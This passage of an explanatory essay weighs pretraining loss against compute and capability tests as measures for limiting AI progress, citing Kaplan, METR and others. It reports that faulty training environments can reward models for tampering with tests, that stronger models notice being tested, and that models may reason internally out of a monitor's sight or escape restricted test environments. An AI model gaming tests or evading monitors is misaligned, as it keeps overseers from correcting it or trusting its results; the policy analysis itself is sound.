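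According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR investigated how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research and concluded that the company's AI capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI that does research. The blogger nostalgebraist doubts this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, because OpenAI's rate of progress had a similar doubling in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it, and Anthropic's did not. Anthropic may therefore have had the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning a year later. If so, its progress could stay at the new rate without speeding up again. The two explanations lead to very different forecasts, and the data on public models are too sparse to choose between them.

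### How developers could get around a limit on loss

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it for a limit, including that it misses reinforcement learning and that developers could manipulate it. Nobody currently gains from a worse loss, so companies probably report it honestly, but under a limit they would want their loss to look high. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises Kaplan's argument that changes to training could make the number worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) adds that the format of the test can also shift it.

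For example, a developer could leave code resembling the test data out of pretraining, then add it in a later stage of training. The pretrained model would predict the test files badly, even though the finished model would be just as capable. An inspector who saw only the loss could not distinguish this workaround from a real restriction, but one who had access to the training data and could choose the test text might.

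The remaining drawback Kaplan sees is that a limit on pretraining alone would shift companies' research toward reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models with aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks with automatic rewards) and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. A faulty environment might reward a model for tampering with a test instead of passing it. As supporting evidence, Kaplan gives automated misalignment scores for four recent models, where lower is better. The scores are 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He warns that the stronger models are also more aware of being tested, which may account for some of the improvement.

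In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) highlights another of Anthropic's points, that companies held at a limit could use the time to look for better training methods. They might then have a large improvement ready when the limit rises. OpenAI's record in 2026 suggests what such an improvement could look like, if gw is right that its models' loss fell so fast because two years of research took effect together.

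### What a better measure would have to count

Compute, loss and tests of finished models respond to different changes.

| Change | Training compute | Pretraining loss | Tests of the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining run | Rises | Falls | Usually improve |
| Better pretraining method, same compute | No change | Falls | Usually improve |
| More reinforcement learning | Rises | No change | Improve |
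| More thinking time in use | No change | No change | Improve |

On this evidence, loss is a better measure of pretraining than compute is. It would have reflected the improvements in method that let Anthropic stay below 10²⁶ operations. But neither measure captures everything. The last column looks best only because it leaves out the weaknesses of the tests: scores depend on which tests people choose, and developers can train for the tests. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* cautions that equal steps on a capability index need not be equal steps in ability, just as a rise in IQ from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase as a rise from 115 to 130. The same holds for loss. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 shows that o3 is much better at the tests, but not how much more useful or dangerous it is.

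A developer can also measure the loss repeatedly during pretraining and stop when it reaches a limit, but the abilities that matter most may appear only after reinforcement learning. By then the expensive part of the work is over, and the company has a model that it will want to use, at least internally. Being able to stop earlier is an advantage of Pachocki's proposal, and Kaplan's examples do not remove it.

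Kaplan would keep loss as one measure among several. He also proposes tracking the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers the limits are meant to prevent, but harder to reduce to a number that everyone accepts. He also supports outside auditors inside the companies, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build the next one. According to IT之家, he acknowledges that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning internally, where a monitor that reads their written reasoning won't find it. He still expects monitors to catch specific kinds of misconduct, such as escaping from a restricted test environment, if the monitors improve along with the models.

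Laws that set thresholds in training compute must also account for improving methods. When Anthropic supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, it treated 10²⁶ operations as a starting point. According to McCandlish, the rules did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, because they relied on this threshold alone. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ instead, a change it thinks would affect its own models more than most competitors'. If methods keep improving sixfold a year, in about 15 months developers will need only 10²⁵ operations to do what now takes 10²⁶.
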